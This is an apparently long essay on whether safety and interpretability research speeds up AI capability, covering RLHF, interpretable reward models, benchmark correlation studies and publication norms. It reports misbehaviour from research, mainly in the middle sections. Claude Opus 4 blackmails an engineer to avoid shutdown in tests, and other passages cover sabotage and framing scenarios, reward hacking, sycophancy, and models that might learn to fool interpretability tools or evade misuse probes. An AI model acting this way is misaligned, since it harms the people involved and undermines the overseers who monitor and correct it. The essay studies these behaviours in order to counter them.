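On the other reading, safety research and capability research are separate, and the first advanced the second. Researchers who wanted to give AI systems the right goals invented a method, and companies used it to turn text predictors into products. The success of those products then attracted money for building more powerful models.

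The second reading fits the evidence better. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests until the team mixed ordinary pre-training into the reinforcement learning. Raters therefore preferred a model that had not become more capable across the board, in Hendrycks and Mazeika's sense. Training the largest InstructGPT model also took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3, which suggests that RLHF mostly brought out abilities GPT-3 already had.

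A model can also please people without serving them well. In 2025 OpenAI found that an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to ChatGPT's extreme flattery. Rewarding a model for satisfying users can therefore make it worse for them, so alignment and usefulness are not the same thing.

It is harder to say how much the safety research hastened capabilities. In the InstructGPT study, raters also preferred a model trained only on human-written answers over the original GPT-3. Companies could therefore have produced fairly helpful assistants without the 2017 method, though probably not as good.

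### Opening up the reward model

Interpretability could help with value alignment by showing what a reward model has learned to reward. An ordinary reward model scores an answer without giving a reason, so developers can't easily spot flaws like those the model in Anthropic's auditing game exploited. If developers could find such flaws, they could correct them before training a model on the scores.

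Zhang and colleagues built a reward model whose scores are sums of readable features. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on activations halfway through a Llama model, using about a billion tokens of ordinary text. They took only the activations at the last token of each text sequence, because they wanted features of whole passages, not single words. They then threw away the layers above the autoencoder and added one weight for each feature, so that the score became

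*r*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *z*ᵢ*w*ᵢ

Here *z*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* at the end of the answer and *w*ᵢ is the weight it receives. The version built from Llama's 8-billion-parameter model has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 can be active at once. The team trained the weights *w*ᵢ, along with the layers below the autoencoder, on an existing set of 80,000 human preferences. Unlike some earlier interpretable reward models, this one did not require people to rate each quality separately.

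GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature from the passages that activated it. A feature for calculations and programming received a positive weight, as did one for ethical considerations. Features for offensive language and for harmful advice received negative weights. When the team then multiplied the weight of a feature linked to safety, scores for good answers to safety questions rose and other scores hardly changed.

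The feature descriptions are less precise than they look. One of the three passages given for the "ethical considerations" feature is a stock closing line that invites the user to ask more questions. If training rewards that line as ethical, a language model could learn to add it to every answer. A developer who reads the passages can at least notice the problem, which would be very hard to do with an ordinary reward model.

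Readability did not reduce the model's overall score. The table compares the model with other models on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model picks the better answer.

| Reward model | Overall score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' model (4.3 billion weights) | 73.6 | 91.3 |
| The same design with a random encoder | 68.4 | 88.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, the best open model of its size class | 71.8 | 94.2 |
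| GPT-4.1 | 72.3 | 87.3 |

The score drops with a random encoder, which suggests that the learned features improve the model and that the extra weights alone don't explain its score. The interpretable model beat Skywork overall but did worse on safety, and more than half of its lead comes from questions with several equally good answers. These scores measure only the reward model's judgement. A language model trained on it might still find answers that score well for the wrong reasons.

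This method is one of the clearer examples of interpretability serving both capability and safety. A product team could lower the weight on profanity for a comedy app, and a safety team could raise the weight on refusing harmful requests. The method also largely avoids the objection to using probes as rewards. The features belong to the judge, not the model being trained, so auditors can still examine that model with tools its training never used.

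### Which alignment training carries over

Even a good reward covers only the situations in which developers use it. Anthropic met this problem in its agentic misalignment test, which puts a model in a fictional company, gives it a goal and offers it an unethical way to protect that goal. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short account of its later work on the problem, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

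Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of the alignment training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tool use. That had been enough for chatbots, but it did not prepare the models to act on their own. The team thinks that in an unfamiliar situation the model reverted to what it had learned in pre-training, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

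The researchers compared several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the model's average rate of misbehaviour across three scenarios that tempt it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens of data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Refusing temptations very similar to the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusing them and explaining the ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
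| More data of the same kind, with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because the rate fell by less than a third even after the team showed the model about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting almost the same temptation. Adding reasons to the answers lowered the rate far more.

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. This data still worked as well as the largest set, which had about 28 times as much text. Its quality depended heavily on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the model still misbehaved in 19% of runs.

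Results on a different test matter more for value alignment, since a developer can always lower a score by training on something close to the test. On a broader automated assessment, the model trained on advice did best in the category of overall misaligned behaviour. Training directly on temptations like those in the test did not reduce misalignment on such held-out measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never committed blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that direct training can hide a problem from the test without removing most of it. Critics see the same danger in training on a model's internals.

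Other unfamiliar kinds of data helped too. Documents about the constitution, combined with fictional stories about well-behaved AI, lowered the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many just described difficult conversations. In experiments on a smaller model, the improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. The model's behaviour in the tests also improved slightly faster when ordinary training conversations included descriptions of tools it had no reason to use.

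This is good evidence that some alignment training carries over to new situations, at least for Claude models of that generation, though how far is unclear. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its training encourages that, and they say their tests cannot rule out catastrophic actions by Opus 4.5. Anthropic applied the methods to every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards, but later models still broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises.

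The study also counts against the view that alignment and capability are inseparable. Claude became able to use tools, but its alignment training did not keep up. The team notes that developers are rapidly adding new kinds of capability training, so they can't assume older alignment data will still work. A more capable model may need new alignment research just to remain as well behaved as the one before it.

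Interpretability played almost no part in these experiments, which compared training data by its effects on behaviour. The team says it does not fully understand why documents teach the constitution better than conversations do, or what a story needs to contain. Its best guess is that the stories change the range of characters the model associates with AIs. Building on OpenAI's work on a "toxic persona" feature, researchers could check this by measuring whether training on the stories weakens similar features in Claude, and whether the stories that weaken them most also prevent the most blackmail.

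## Measuring whether research favours safety or capability

Capability and safety can change at different rates, as they did when Claude learned to use tools, so researchers can try to measure both and see which one a piece of work improves.

### The balance between safety and capability

Safety research has a capabilities externality, in Hendrycks and Mazeika's sense, when it also improves general capabilities. Suppose an image classifier labels 75% of ordinary photographs correctly and detects 80% of the photographs that show something absent from its training data. One researcher raises the detection rate to 85% without changing the labelling accuracy. Another also raises it to 85%, but by building a better classifier that labels 80% of ordinary photographs correctly. The first researcher has clearly made the classifier safer. The second researcher's effect on safety is less clear, because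 the gain in detection came with a capabilities externality.

Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capability, and preferably to avoid capabilities externalities altogether. They speak loosely of a "safety-capabilities ratio", but dividing one score by the other would mean little, since the two have different units. Their standard is that research should improve safety more than ordinary progress would have done. One way to write this is

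gain beyond the default = Δ*S* − βΔ*C*

Here Δ*S* and Δ*C* are the changes in safety and capability, and β is the increase in safety that usually comes with one extra point of capability. If each extra point of accuracy normally brings one extra point of detection, the first researcher's gain is 5 points and the second's is zero.

Capability work can improve safety. Pre-training, for example, makes models more accurate and more robust to unusual inputs. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that an agent that understands its surroundings better may cause fewer accidents, and an agent that plans further ahead may avoid irreversible actions. The suggestion about planning looks weaker now, since persistence gave OpenAI's long-running agents more chances to misbehave.

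Safety work can also improve capability. Their main example is training on human preferences, which can make models more capable because people prefer smarter models. To reduce such side effects, they suggest teaching models lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, instead of preferences about tasks like summarising and coding.

Interpretability, which Hendrycks and Mazeika call transparency, is in neither list of examples. They hope it will expose deception and unexpected abilities, and eventually let people predict a model's behaviour without testing it. In a rough rating of 12 safety problems, they give transparency the top mark for importance but the lowest marks for neglectedness and tractability, and its total is the lowest of the 12. None of these marks measures capabilities externalities, so they do not apply their own standard to interpretability.

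Some researchers object that they have to advance capabilities to study the dangers of advanced models. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many safety problems don't require this, and that the rest of the field will supply more capable models anyway. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, supports both sides. Nobody could study it properly until models had it, but safety researchers didn't have to build it themselves.

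### Extracting one capability score

*Safetywashing*, which Hendrycks also worked on, examines the benchmarks researchers use to measure safety. Its title refers to presenting a gain in capability as an advance in safety. If a safety score rises whenever a model gets more capable, a company can train a larger model and advertise the result as safety progress.

Ren and colleagues first needed a measure of capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks that separates the models most. The score of model *i* is

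capability scoreᵢ = Σ *w*ⱼ*B*ᵢⱼ

where *B*ᵢⱼ is its rescaled result on benchmark *j* and *w*ⱼ is that benchmark's weight. The method works because models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others. This single score captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models, and about 78% among 27 base models, which have had only pre-training.

The team then compared each model's capability score with its score on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. This uses only the order of the models:

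ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d*ᵢ is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table shows the calculation for two imaginary safety benchmarks and five models, where rank 1 is the most capable or the safest.

| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank, first benchmark | *d*² | Safety rank, second benchmark | *d*² |
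|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Birch | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Cedar | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Elm | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Fir | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | 26 |

For the first benchmark, ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The models rank in almost the same order on safety as on capability, so a company could probably rank higher just by building a more capable model, and a higher score would be poor evidence of safety work. For the second, ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. More capable models are slightly less safe on the whole, so greater capability alone probably won't raise the score.

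A low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since a benchmark that ranked models at random would have an average correlation of zero. Five models are also too few for firm conclusions. If the safety ranks were random, a correlation of −0.3 or lower would occur about a third of the time, and one of 0.9 or higher about 4% of the time.

### Results by research area

Ren and colleagues count a correlation below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. The table gives the main results for chat models. A higher safety score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to score worse on safety.

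| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Ethics | Knowledge of moral norms (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| | Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Bias | Three tests | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Supervising models on hard tasks | GPQA | 0.78 |
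| | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Calibration (correlation with accuracy) | Brier score | 0.96 |
| | Root-mean-square calibration error | 0.20 |
| Resistance to attack | Older tests with altered or misleading text | 0.46 to 0.82 |
| | Three kinds of jailbreak | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity tests | −0.88 to −0.81 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. On some others, more capable models did worse. They knew more about weapons and agreed with users more readily, so more capable models are not safer in every respect.

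Two tests of the same property can give very different results. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model is 70% confident in every answer and gets 70% right, while another is 90% confident and gets 95% right. The first is perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, where lower is better, adds together two terms:

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

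The first model scores 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, and the second scores 0.0025 + 0.0475 = 0.05. The second has the better score because it answers more questions correctly, although its calibration is worse. The root-mean-square error uses only the first term, so it largely removes the effect of accuracy. Ren and colleagues recommend designing safety benchmarks that control for capability in this way.

Ren and colleagues' study did not cover interpretability. It left out transparency, anomaly detection and hidden "trojan" behaviour because these areas had no well-established benchmarks. The finding about half of the benchmarks therefore can't show whether interpretability research favours safety or capability. Two years later, Barez and colleagues still called evaluation methods and safety benchmarks the most pressing open problems in mechanistic interpretability.

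### Later measurements

Later studies have not filled this gap, but they show how hard it is to measure safety. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Capability benchmarks again ranked the models similarly. But benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as refusal or bias, often ranked them differently, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to other benchmarks of the same kind. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

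One widely used bias test says only that Maria and John often go to the gym, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on this test correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Companies often report this test as their only measure of bias.

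They also found that models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a researcher could improve one safety score while worsening another. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused data from *Safetywashing* and found that many of the benchmarks that correlated weakly with capability also correlated weakly with one another. A single capability score can reasonably summarise many tests, but safety seems to have no equivalent.

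Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The correlation between this benchmark's safety score and general knowledge was 0.71 when the score counted errors on both safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when it counted just errors on safe ones. With seven models, two of the benchmarks seemed to be negatively correlated (−0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

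Researchers can also classify the same benchmark differently. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested whether models tend to use dangerous abilities, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured general capability by a model's rating on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues had listed as an alignment benchmark.

### Correlations depend on how developers trained the models

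A correlation between capability and safety across released models partly reflects their developers' choices. Newer models may be safer as well as more capable because developers added safety training while they improved capability. In that case, a high correlation would not mean that capability had improved safety.

One company's decision can change the result greatly. Suppose the five models above are tested on knowledge about weapons, and their safety ranking is the exact reverse of their capability ranking, so ρ = −1. The company behind Ash, the most capable model, then removes this knowledge from it, which makes it the safest of the five. The safety ranks become 1, 5, 4, 3 and 2, and ρ rises to 0, although the benchmark and the other four models haven't changed.

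The results in *Safetywashing* show that training affects how safety scores correlate with capability. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks had a correlation with capability of −0.79 among base models but −0.31 among chat models. For one bias test, the correlation was 0.31 among base models and −0.37 among chat models. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar general knowledge differed in safety depending on who made them. After they adjusted for knowledge, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in one safety test and over half in another. They could not show that the developers' training choices caused these differences.

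Correlations are a practical first guess at which problems will remain as models grow, especially if researchers compare models trained in similar ways. Ren and colleagues recommend checking the correlations again whenever training techniques change. These are good reasons to use correlations to choose research problems, but not to treat a whole research area as permanently safety or capability work.

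Successful safety research could make its own benchmark look like a capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues want techniques that make safety improve automatically as models grow. If every developer adopted such a technique, safety and capability would rise together, and the benchmark would correlate highly with capability even though it measured safety.

### Why the method does not transfer to interpretability

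The method in *Safetywashing* requires a safety score for each model, but interpretability tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders are not benchmarks that score models. The result of applying one to a model depends on the tool and the researcher as well as the model.

Researchers could create such a score by, for example, planting the same ten flaws in each of 26 models, giving auditors the same tools and counting the flaws they find. A correlation of 0.9 between this score and capability would mean that more capable models are easier to audit, so the problem might shrink as models improve. A clearly negative correlation would mean that the tools work less well on more capable models. Either result would help a funder decide how much work the tools need.

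But neither would show whether the tools help anyone build a more capable model. The tools would be the same for all 26 models, so the comparison could reveal differences between the models but not the effect of the tools. To measure that effect, researchers have to keep the model the same and vary the tools.

### Testing a model with and without the tool

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure how much a method improves its safety goal, then measure its effect on general capability. For an interpretability method, this means testing the same model twice:

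Δ*S* = safety with the method − safety without it

Δ*C* = capability with the method − capability without it

*SEDATE* (2026) reports the capability part of such a test for a safety method that intervenes on a small set of a model's neurons. It compares seven models with and without the intervention on five general benchmarks, including reading comprehension, school mathematics and summarising.

The stated purpose of that comparison is to check that making a model safer doesn't make it less useful. Hendrycks and Mazeika worry instead that safety work might make a model more capable. The same measurements can serve both purposes, but researchers may interpret them differently. If a model's mathematics score rose by five points, a researcher checking for damage would welcome it, while one applying the balance test would count it as a capabilities externality.

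This test and *Safetywashing* can lead to different conclusions about the same research. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models generally hallucinate less, and concluded that companies could easily use hallucination benchmarks for safetywashing. But Goodfire's system greatly reduced Gemma's hallucinations without changing the model's general ability much. Both results can be correct, because even if more capable models generally score better on a benchmark, a method can improve one model's score without making that model more capable.

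A good test also needs a comparison with simpler methods. Barez and colleagues ask whether researchers could do safety tasks as well without interpretability. If, for example, steering reduces harmful answers from 20% to 8%, but a prompt asking the model to be responsible reduces them to 9%, interpretability accounts for only one percentage point of the twelve-point reduction.

The test has to cover the whole system when the tool only reads activations. A misuse probe doesn't change the model's answers, so testing the model alone would give zero for both Δ*S* and Δ*C*. The probe improves safety only when the service blocks or reviews the conversations it flags, and the drawbacks are delays and wrongly blocked requests.

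Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to the rule of holding the model constant. Early work on whether image classifiers could cope with blurred or noisy pictures used measures that controlled for general accuracy. Later researchers drifted towards measures that did not, which made more capable models look more robust. Interpretability researchers face the same temptation. For example, a company could release a new model and a new monitoring tool together and credit the tool with the whole improvement in safety.

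### Delayed and indirect effects

Testing a model with and without a tool measures only the tool's effect on that model. The discovery of induction heads did not change the models in which researchers found them, so Δ*C* would have been zero, but nine months later the discovery influenced the design of a new architecture. The test would have been misleading for human feedback too, which lowered some standard scores but made language models far more valuable as products.

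Interpretability research can reduce safety in indirect ways that scores from a single model would not show. Bereska and Gavves warn that people who overestimate interpretability tools may trust a model too much or neglect other safety work. They also note that researchers may need to automate interpretability to apply it to large models, and that this automation could help AI systems improve themselves.

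Hendrycks and Mazeika's X-Risk Sheet is a questionnaire that covers some of what these scores miss. It asks researchers how their work might hasten general capabilities, and whether it helps research on goals such as efficiency, reasoning or planning. It also asks whether the work advances safety along with "other capabilities or the study of AI". Almost any interpretability researcher would have to answer yes to that, since the field studies how AI models work. The sheet's instructions say that no single answer is decisive.

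One completed sheet covers a paper on teaching agents to behave morally in text adventures. According to the sheet, the main method has no obvious capabilities externality. But to finish their experiments in a reasonable time, the researchers modified a widely used software library to make GPT-2 generate text more efficiently. The sheet lists this change as a contribution to general capabilities, though a minor one because similar tools already existed. Comparing agents with and without the moral training would not have revealed this contribution.

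The questionnaire relies on researchers to foresee the consequences of their own work and report them honestly. Someone filling it in for the induction-head study in 2022 could have written that the findings might inspire better architectures, but would have had little basis for estimating how much the findings would help.

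## Whether to publish interpretability findings

The researchers who discovered induction heads had to decide whether to publish their work, though they could hardly have predicted which architectures it would inspire. People debating such decisions mostly weigh how much a finding would help alignment against how much it would help capability. They also consider who would read it and what would be lost by keeping it secret.

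The alternative to publishing is often to share the finding privately. Suppose 200 alignment researchers and 2,000 capability researchers would use a finding if it were public, and 150 of the alignment researchers already belong to a private group. Publication then adds 50 alignment researchers and all 2,000 capability researchers. If the group has only 20 members, publication adds 180 alignment researchers, and the case for it is much stronger. The decision also depends on how useful the finding is to each kind of researcher, since it may be far more useful to one than to the other.

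### The defender's advantage

Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, argues that interpretability tools help alignment much more than capability if people use them correctly. He borrows the idea from biosecurity, where some research helps defenders more than attackers. Someone who creates a deadlier virus to develop a vaccine may fail to develop the vaccine, and even if they succeed, an attacker could alter the virus to evade it. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses carries less risk because nobody has to create a dangerous virus first. Protective equipment and better ventilation have the same advantage.

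Interpretability resembles the broad vaccine in that researchers can use it on existing models, including small ones, without building a more capable one. They can also use it during training, before deployment. If a tool showed that a model was dangerous, the developer could switch the model off at once, while a capability researcher with the same tool would still have to devise an improvement. Hobbhahn adds that capability researchers can make progress by trying things and measuring the results, but he doesn't see how alignment can succeed in the long run without a detailed understanding of the system.

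The extra work that capability researchers would have to do is weak protection, because there are many of them, companies pay them to do this work, and the step from induction heads to H3 took nine months. The parallel with vaccines is also imperfect, because a tool that explains how networks compute could be quite useful to someone designing networks, while a vaccine gives little help to someone designing a virus.

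Hobbhahn accepts that some findings lack the advantage. He worries most about cases where researchers know how to improve a system but not why the improvement works, as with scaling laws. He also thought that Neel Nanda's analysis of the small network that learned modular addition might eventually lead to faster training, though he approved of publishing it. Nanda replied that work on toy models worried him least. He thought any harm would come indirectly, in ways nobody could predict, and he expected the benefits to outweigh it.

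One commenter worried that a future AI trained on the internet would know every published interpretability tool and might learn to fool it, and suggested that researchers keep their tools in an encrypted or offline library. This worry seems less far-fetched now that models recognise safety tests, although it is much easier for a model to recognise a test than to control its own activations. An offline library would also keep the tools from the many researchers who might have found flaws in them.

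### A trusted network

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued for keeping some interpretability research private in *If interpretability research goes well it may get dangerous* (2023). He supports the research and guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. He also thought that the field needed to grow and that secrecy would hinder this. But he expected that a field good enough to make a real difference to safety would find serious capability improvements before it had made AI safe, so it would have to start working in private before it found them.

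Soares would like a network across organisations whose members share findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He thinks it is much more important to keep direct capability research private than interpretability findings, and says that people who want AI insights kept secret should start with capability research. He presents publication as a trade-off that researchers have to judge for themselves.

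A commenter on Soares's post suggested how closed research might work. Researchers would stop publishing once they felt they were "really getting somewhere", and then work only with people bound by a legal or honour-based confidentiality agreement. A central list would name trusted people and organisations, who could talk on a forum off the public internet. The commenter accepted that this would slow research down.

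Nobody in the debate had a detailed plan for restricting access to findings. In another discussion, a supporter of closure admitted that, for lack of a better idea, they mostly meant keeping findings inside a single research group. The same person imagined a preprint site where authors choose their readers, but couldn't picture it working. Many of the obvious candidates for a restricted group also work for companies that build the most powerful models. A member's promise not to advance capabilities would mean little if their colleagues could use the finding.

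### Criteria for a single finding

In a forum post the same year, Hobbhahn and a co-author concluded that there is no general answer. They recommended widely publishing work that is unlikely to advance capabilities much, and at first sharing work that could advance them a lot with only a few trusted people and organisations.

They expected the most foundational insights to carry the most risk, because these can change how engineers design or train models. Detection methods such as probes seemed safer, and papers that find one more example of a known kind of mechanism seemed safer still. They also asked authors to consider how wide an audience a finding needs. A private document reaches only selected readers. A post on an alignment forum is public, but an unusually high share of its readers care about alignment. Most readers of preprints and conference papers don't, but academics need these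 publications for their careers, and the papers attract newcomers to the field. A post can also go viral and reach far more people than its author intended.

They favored caution by default because nobody can unpublish a finding. They also warned against taking reassurance from past publications that caused no harm, because a few findings probably account for most of the benefit and most of the harm. If one finding in 20 gives capability research a serious boost, a researcher who publishes five findings still has a 77% chance of seeing no harm, so that record is weak evidence that a sixth would be safe.

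Hobbhahn and his co-author knew of only two capability papers that interpretability had clearly prompted, both of which drew on induction heads. But they thought that as tools became more useful for alignment, they would probably become more useful for capability too. In that case, interpretability may have contributed little to capability only because its tools were still poor.

### Whether interpretability deserves special caution

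Some readers thought even this was too cautious. One argued that because far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, anything that speeds up interpretability improves the balance between them. Researchers rarely improve a model's performance by accident, given how many others are trying to do it on purpose and finding it hard. A researcher who strongly suspects that a finding advances capabilities should perhaps hold it back, but the same applies to findings outside interpretability.

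Another reader answered that good intentions are no guarantee, since the scientists who worked on nuclear fission were not all trying to make weapons. This reader would hire Chris Olah, the pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, to build advanced AI as fast as possible, and suggested surveying machine-learning experts on what an engineer should read. The two readers discussed a bet on whether any of Olah's work would be among the ten most recommended pieces. The first reader put the odds against it at about four to one. The second, who was more worried, wanted two-to-one odds to bet on Olah, and so did not treat it as more likely than not either. Nobody seems to have run the survey, which would measure reputation more than effect.

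They also disagreed about the size of the effect. The second reader guessed that publication norms across the field could change the speed of capability progress by about 10%, and the chance of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 percentage points. The first thought that almost no individual has a substantial effect on capabilities. Both could be right, since a norm covers thousands of decisions that each have little effect. But 10% looks high for interpretability alone, given how few of the field's findings have led to better models.

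A third participant took the hardest line, arguing that researchers could not reliably align a model unless they understood it well enough to write an equivalent program by hand, and that anyone who understood models that well could also improve them enormously. If so, interpretability that poses no danger is not much use for alignment either. The uses that developers have since found count against this view, because a probe that detects misuse improves safety with far less understanding. But those uses may not be enough for a model that hides its intentions, which was the case this participant had in mind.

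The harm done by secrecy depends on how interpretability advances. If it advances through a few big insights, a small group could keep them private and lose relatively little. One contributor argued that it advances more like software, through thousands of small improvements by people who use a tool and complain about it. This contributor would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models fairly easily. A sceptic replied that people can understand every part of a system they build and still not understand the whole.

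### Choosing safer research

A researcher can avoid some of these decisions by choosing a different project. Nanda, whom Hobbhahn and his co-author consulted, thought this choice matters more than publication rules, because work that would do harm if published is probably not worth doing. He wanted a field that values understanding models over making them better. Stephen Casper, whom they also consulted, took a similar view of risky projects and added that people who do take them on should have no financial stake in the results.

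Elliot Mckernon and Justin Shovelain (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, offer more specific advice. They consider it safest to work on a safety problem with no use for capabilities. Within interpretability, they think it is much safer to study what an AI values than how it plans, because engineers could use findings about how it plans to make it plan better. They also prefer tools that explain AI to people over tools that explain AI to itself, because the second kind could help a system improve its own design. Studies of one narrow mechanism in one model also seem fairly safe to them.

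This seems to contradict Hobbhahn, who thought general methods have a clearer defender's advantage than a deep understanding of one phenomenon. But this claim is about the amount of harm, and Hobbhahn's is about the balance between helping alignment and helping capability. A narrow study can do little harm because it has little effect of any kind. A general tool may help alignment more than capability and still help capability a lot. A researcher who wants to avoid harm would therefore choose the narrow study, while one who wants to improve the balance might choose the general tool.

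The preference for explaining AI to people has become hard to put into practice. Language models now write most descriptions of features, and AI agents use interpretability tools to audit other models. If a method produces text that an auditor can read, an AI doing research can read it too.

Mckernon and Shovelain suggest containing powerful findings, much as high-security laboratories keep the surviving samples of smallpox virus because science may need them. They call the analogy imperfect. A guard can count vials, but an employee who changes jobs takes ideas along, and other researchers can discover the same ideas for themselves.

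Mckernon and Shovelain also consider what happens if cautious researchers leave the field. Companies would continue the work for commercial reasons, perhaps with less care about what they publish. Mckernon and Shovelain suspect this effect is small because safety-minded researchers were already a small minority. They add that if developers are going to deploy extremely powerful AI whatever anyone does, interpretability becomes more valuable and its side effects on capability matter less.

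### A misuse probe and a finding about attention

Suppose a team trains a probe that detects requests for help with making a pathogen. Publishing the method would directly benefit safety, because other companies could use it to protect their own services, which secrecy would leave less protected. The probe doesn't change the model, so it adds almost nothing to capability. All of the criteria favour publication.

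Attackers who can test their requests against a probe can learn to evade it, so the team should publish how it built the probe and how often it fails, but keep the trained weights private. The debate of 2022 and 2023 focused on capability and included little about evasion, which is the more practical worry for a misuse monitor.

Whether to publish a probe for reward hacking is harder to judge. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear signal in models' activations during reward hacking, and probes that can detect it in real time. The company released a full paper. Another developer could use such a probe to catch cheating agents, which helps safety, or could add its score to the training reward. Training on the score might produce an agent that really solves its tasks, which is a gain in capability, or one that cheats in a way the probe misses. Hobbhahn and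 his co-author had warned of this second outcome, in which developers train on a published safety test. Their criteria cover this risk but not how to weigh it against the benefit.

It can also be clear whether to publish a finding about attention. The discovery of attention sinks helped engineers run language models on long texts but revealed little about alignment. Anyone who thinks capability research should stay private should think the same of this discovery, even though it concerns model internals. A rule that covers only papers labelled "interpretability" could also miss the informal studies of attention that Potts counts as part of the field.

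Induction heads are the difficult case. The finding was foundational, so by these criteria its discoverers should have shown it to a small circle first in 2022. Two new architectures followed within a year, which suggests that this caution was warranted. But neither replaced the transformer, and the finding also gave other researchers a mechanism that some still study. One commenter admired the research but thought publishing it had been "pretty harmful", partly because it inspired Hyena. Another replied that drawing many researchers into useful interpretability work would be a huge benefit. Even with hindsight, it is hard to say whether publishing it did more good than harm.

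### What laboratories publish

Leading laboratories still publish a lot of interpretability research, some of it at an early stage. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved tool for reading the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Ayonrinde and Lindsey nevertheless released their code and an interactive demonstration.

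Lindsey sees a reason for openness in the growing need, after recent incidents of misbehaviour by AI systems, for "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment". This reason applies more to investigations of incidents than to discoveries about how attention works. Google DeepMind has published its designs for misuse probes, and OpenAI has published its work on the features behind emergent misalignment. Nanda and colleagues announced their team's change of strategy on LessWrong, where outsiders could criticise it.

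Researchers at different organisations already collaborate in public. Sharkey and colleagues, who include people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, published their list of the field's open problems in a journal. If they had shared it only within a closed network, the students and academics who might solve the problems would not have seen it.

Withheld findings are much harder to identify, because they usually leave no public trace. Laboratories' public statements more often explain why they publish than why they don't. Commercial interest is one likely reason for secrecy, since McGrath expected any large company that bought Goodfire's training methods to want exclusive rights. Access for outside researchers can also come with conditions on publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Goodfire and three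 other organisations would examine the company's systems from inside. The announcement includes rules on publication and disclosure periods.

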